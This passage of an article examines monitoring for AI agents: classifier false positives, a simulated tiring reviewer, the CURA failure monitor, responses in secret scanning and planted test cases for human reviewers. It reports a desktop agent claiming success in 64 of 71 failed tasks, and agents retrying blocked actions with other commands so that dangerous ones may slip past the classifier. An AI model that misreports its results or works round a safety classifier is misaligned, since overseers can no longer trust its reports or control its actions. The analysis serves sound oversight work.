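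But one wrong block makes another more likely. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. Suppose a company's own file server isn't on the list of trusted destinations. The classifier blocks an upload to it, the agent tries the same upload with another command, and the classifier blocks that too. If one action in 250 were wrongly blocked, and each further attempt had a 50% chance of being blocked, three blocks in a row would happen about once in 1,000 actions, compared with once in 16 million if blocks were independent.

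Clustering also makes the figure of 5,000 misleading. If all the wrong blocks fell in one of 20 equally sized projects, that project would have a false positive rate of 8% and reach the limit after about 250 actions, while the others would never reach it. The remedy is to give the classifier the information it lacks. Anthropic lets organisations list the repositories, storage and web domains they trust so that the classifier stops blocking routine work.

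Retrying can also give a dangerous action more chances to get past the classifier, which missed 17% of real overeager actions. If an agent made three attempts at the same dangerous goal and each had an independent 17% chance of being missed, at least one would get through 43% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, since a classifier that catches one attempt is likely to catch the others.

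Some automated runs have nobody to ask. In March 2026, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached a limit. It now refuses the action and lets the agent keep working, so a false positive can leave part of a task undone without anyone noticing until later.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

Sending fewer actions to people could in principle stop more harm, if each review makes the next one less careful. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, worked out what would follow from this assumption in a simulation. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action depends on n, the number of reviews so far, and K, the number they can do before they tire:

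```
reliability = max(0.2,  1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − K))
```

With K = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. The catch rate then falls to half by the 50th review and to one in five from the 65th onwards.

Turan labelled 125 agent actions by hand, choosing mostly difficult ones, and had a program give each a risk score. Actions below a cut-off ran automatically, and the rest went to the simulated reviewer. Turan then moved the cut-off to find where the fewest dangerous actions got through:

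| Reviews before tiring (K) | Best share to send to the reviewer | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through if everything goes to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending the reviewer every action does worse because each extra harmless action delays the dangerous ones queued behind it until the reviewer is more tired.

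Turan also scored the program assuming no reviewer fatigue, with a penalty of 1 for a false alarm and 5 or 50 for a miss, depending on the action. The policy with the lowest total penalty was to send almost everything to the reviewer. The cost rule gives the same result whenever misses carry a high penalty and using the reviewer's attention carries none.

However, Turan assumed the fatigue and did not measure it. The best share falls below 100% because the reviewer in the model gets worse with every review after K. Turan acknowledges this and proposes a study with real reviewers.

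Both 64% and 72% would also be poor targets. Of the 125 actions, 83 were dangerous or needed approval. Such actions make up a much smaller share of a coding agent's ordinary work, so sending 64% of that work to a person would mostly waste their time.

The model also assumes that the reviewer starts out perfect. The paid testers in Anthropic's study refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, which is below the model's worst rate of 20%. If real reviewers perform similarly, reducing their workload would help much less than the model predicts, because they would miss most dangerous commands even before they got tired.

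### Setting a false alarm budget in advance

A team can instead set a limit on false alarms and tune the monitor to it. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, did this for an agent that operates a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Their monitor looks for failed tasks rather than leaked secrets. The agent completed 290 of 361 test tasks. In 64 of the 71 failures, it reported success at the end, so its own reports were an unreliable way to detect failure.

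CURA watches how much text the agent produces, whether it uses phrases like "going in circles", how the screen changes, and other outward signs. It turns them into a score for each step and keeps a running total:

```
new total = max(0,  old total + score for this step − 0.5)
```

An alarm goes off when the total reaches a threshold. To choose the threshold, Kumar and colleagues set aside some successful runs, started with a very high threshold, and lowered it as long as a statistical test showed that the share of these runs with a false alarm stayed within the allowed limit. The procedure needs no failed runs. It gives 95% confidence that the share of successful runs with a false alarm is within that limit, provided future runs resemble the ones used for tuning.

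The precision in this table is calculated from the study's counts:

| Budget | False alarm rate | Failures detected | Precision | Typical warning before the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28% | 74% | 42 steps |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42% | 61% | 31 steps |
| 20% | 15.9% | 61% | 48% | 19 steps |

On successful runs not used for tuning, false alarms also stayed within the budget on average. Detection was a few points lower. At the 10% budget, CURA then found 41% of failures, while a simple alarm based on the amount of text or the number of steps found 34%. At the 5% budget, the alarm based on the amount of text did slightly better than CURA.

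Precision also depends on the base rate of failure, so a false alarm budget doesn't guarantee it. About one in five tasks failed in this test. If one in 1,000 failed, the monitor with the 10% budget would have a precision below 1%. The budget also doesn't limit how many failures the monitor misses. CURA detected none of the failures in document and media-player tasks, where the agent usually finished quickly and wrongly without showing any trouble.

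The threshold didn't work under other conditions either. When Kumar and colleagues gave the agent a stronger planning model, the false alarm rate tripled. A company that updates its agents every few weeks would have to retune the monitor after each update. All the failures came from one system on one set of tasks, and the agent wasn't trying to avoid detection.

The study also shows that the response to an alarm matters. Stopping the agent at each alarm cut the share of completed tasks from 80% to 72%. When an alarm instead triggered correction by a stronger AI model, 23 of 70 failed tasks succeeded on a second run. The correction may also have done some harm, since 8 of the 46 successful tasks that had raised a false alarm failed when rerun with it, though some of those might have failed on a second run anyway.

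A secret scanner could use the same kind of budget, but testing it would require a lot of harmless text. To show with 95% confidence that its false positive rate is below 0.1%, it would have to scan about 3,000 independent harmless strings without an alert. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, the rate in Axelsson's example, it would have to scan about 300,000. Because the strings must be independent, fifty copies of the same build number would count as one.

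### Matching the response to the evidence

The methods described earlier give evidence of very different strength, so a scanner doesn't have to respond to all of it in the same way. This table applies the cost rule to an agent that is about to send a string somewhere new. It is a proposal, not a tested design:

| Evidence | What could still be wrong | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| A service accepts the key | It may be bait or have little access | Block |
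| The checksum is valid | The token may be revoked or an example | Block, and let the agent try without it |
| The string fits a provider's pattern | It may be a test key or placeholder | Ask, if the pattern is distinctive |
| Only the entropy is high | It is probably an identifier | Log |

The row for provider patterns includes both Telegram's distinctive format and GitHub's old one, which matches any full commit ID, so a team should place each pattern according to that pattern's own record. Asking the user makes sense when they know something the scanner can't find out, such as whether a key belongs to a practice account.

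Where a credential goes matters as much as the string itself. By default, Anthropic's classifier lets an agent read a `.env` file and send a credential to the service it belongs to, but blocks it from printing a live credential into the conversation or a file. A scanner that looked only at the string would treat the allowed and blocked actions alike.

How precise a monitor needs to be also depends on the harm an action could do. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, recommends leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automatic rules and keeping human review for irreversible, unfamiliar or high-impact ones.

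### A plain production password

This scheme wouldn't even log the database password `otter-Tram-62`, because the password provides none of the four kinds of evidence in the table. Yet it may give access to every customer's records.

The scheme fails here because it ranks only the formal evidence. The cost rule multiplies the loss by the probability based on all the evidence. Suppose the name `PGPASSWORD` and the server's address make it 30% likely that the string is a live production password, and that leaking it would create 2,400 minutes of work. The expected loss is then 720 minutes. For a verified key to a test environment, where a leak would create 10 minutes of work, the expected loss is at most 10 minutes. The password should get the stronger response, even though the evidence for it is weaker.

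A monitor can block an action on weak evidence if a mistaken block would do little harm. When the agent uses the password to query the database it belongs to, the monitor should let the command run. When the agent tries to commit `debug.log` with the password in it, the monitor can block the commit with a message to leave that line out. If the string turns out to be harmless, the project loses one line of a log. A mistaken block on a test file could do more damage, since the agent might replace a value that the test needs.

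A company can also strengthen the evidence by comparing strings with the passwords in its own secret manager, as the industrial scanner described earlier does. An exact match with a distinctive password is nearly as strong evidence as a successful login. The monitor has to rely on context for passwords that aren't in a secret manager, and a rule that blocked only verified keys would miss all of them.

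### Planted test cases

The response rate is the least known number in these calculations, and it can't be determined from approval records. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examines 11,429 reviews by 400 people who each checked at least ten code changes from AI agents, and compares each person's early and late approval rates. A rise could mean that the reviewers became careless or that the agents' code got better.

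A planted error avoids this problem because the testers know the right answer. Mitchell and colleagues suggest hiding known errors in an agent's output to check whether the person overseeing it still catches them. They would treat a miss as a sign that the person needs a break, a change of task or retraining. Reid and colleagues recommend running the same kind of test at the normal workload. They also suggest setting a maximum number of reviews per person and, if the queue grows beyond that, slowing the agents down, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers.

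A tester could check a secret scanner by putting a fake key into a file that an agent is about to commit, then recording whether the scanner raises an alert and whether the person acts on it. The share of planted keys that someone stops directly estimates recall times response rate, at least for keys of that kind. When testing approval prompts, the tester can change only the displayed command, as Anthropic did, so that a careless "yes" does no harm.

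A small test measures a reviewer's catch rate only roughly. If the reviewer catches 18 of 20 planted cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. That range includes 76%, the rate at which the two hypothetical monitors are equal, so the test couldn't show which one to use.

Planting cases also changes what it measures. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and a tester adds ten more, the share of prompts that deserve a refusal rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. Reviewers who know tests are coming may read more carefully, which is useful, but the measured rate then applies only while the tests continue. They may also learn to recognise the planted cases and catch only those.

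Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to judge employees. They also warn that a measure can stop being useful once people aim for a good score. A reviewer who loses a bonus for each missed case could get a perfect score by refusing everything. The testers therefore also need to count refusals of harmless actions, which are false positives.
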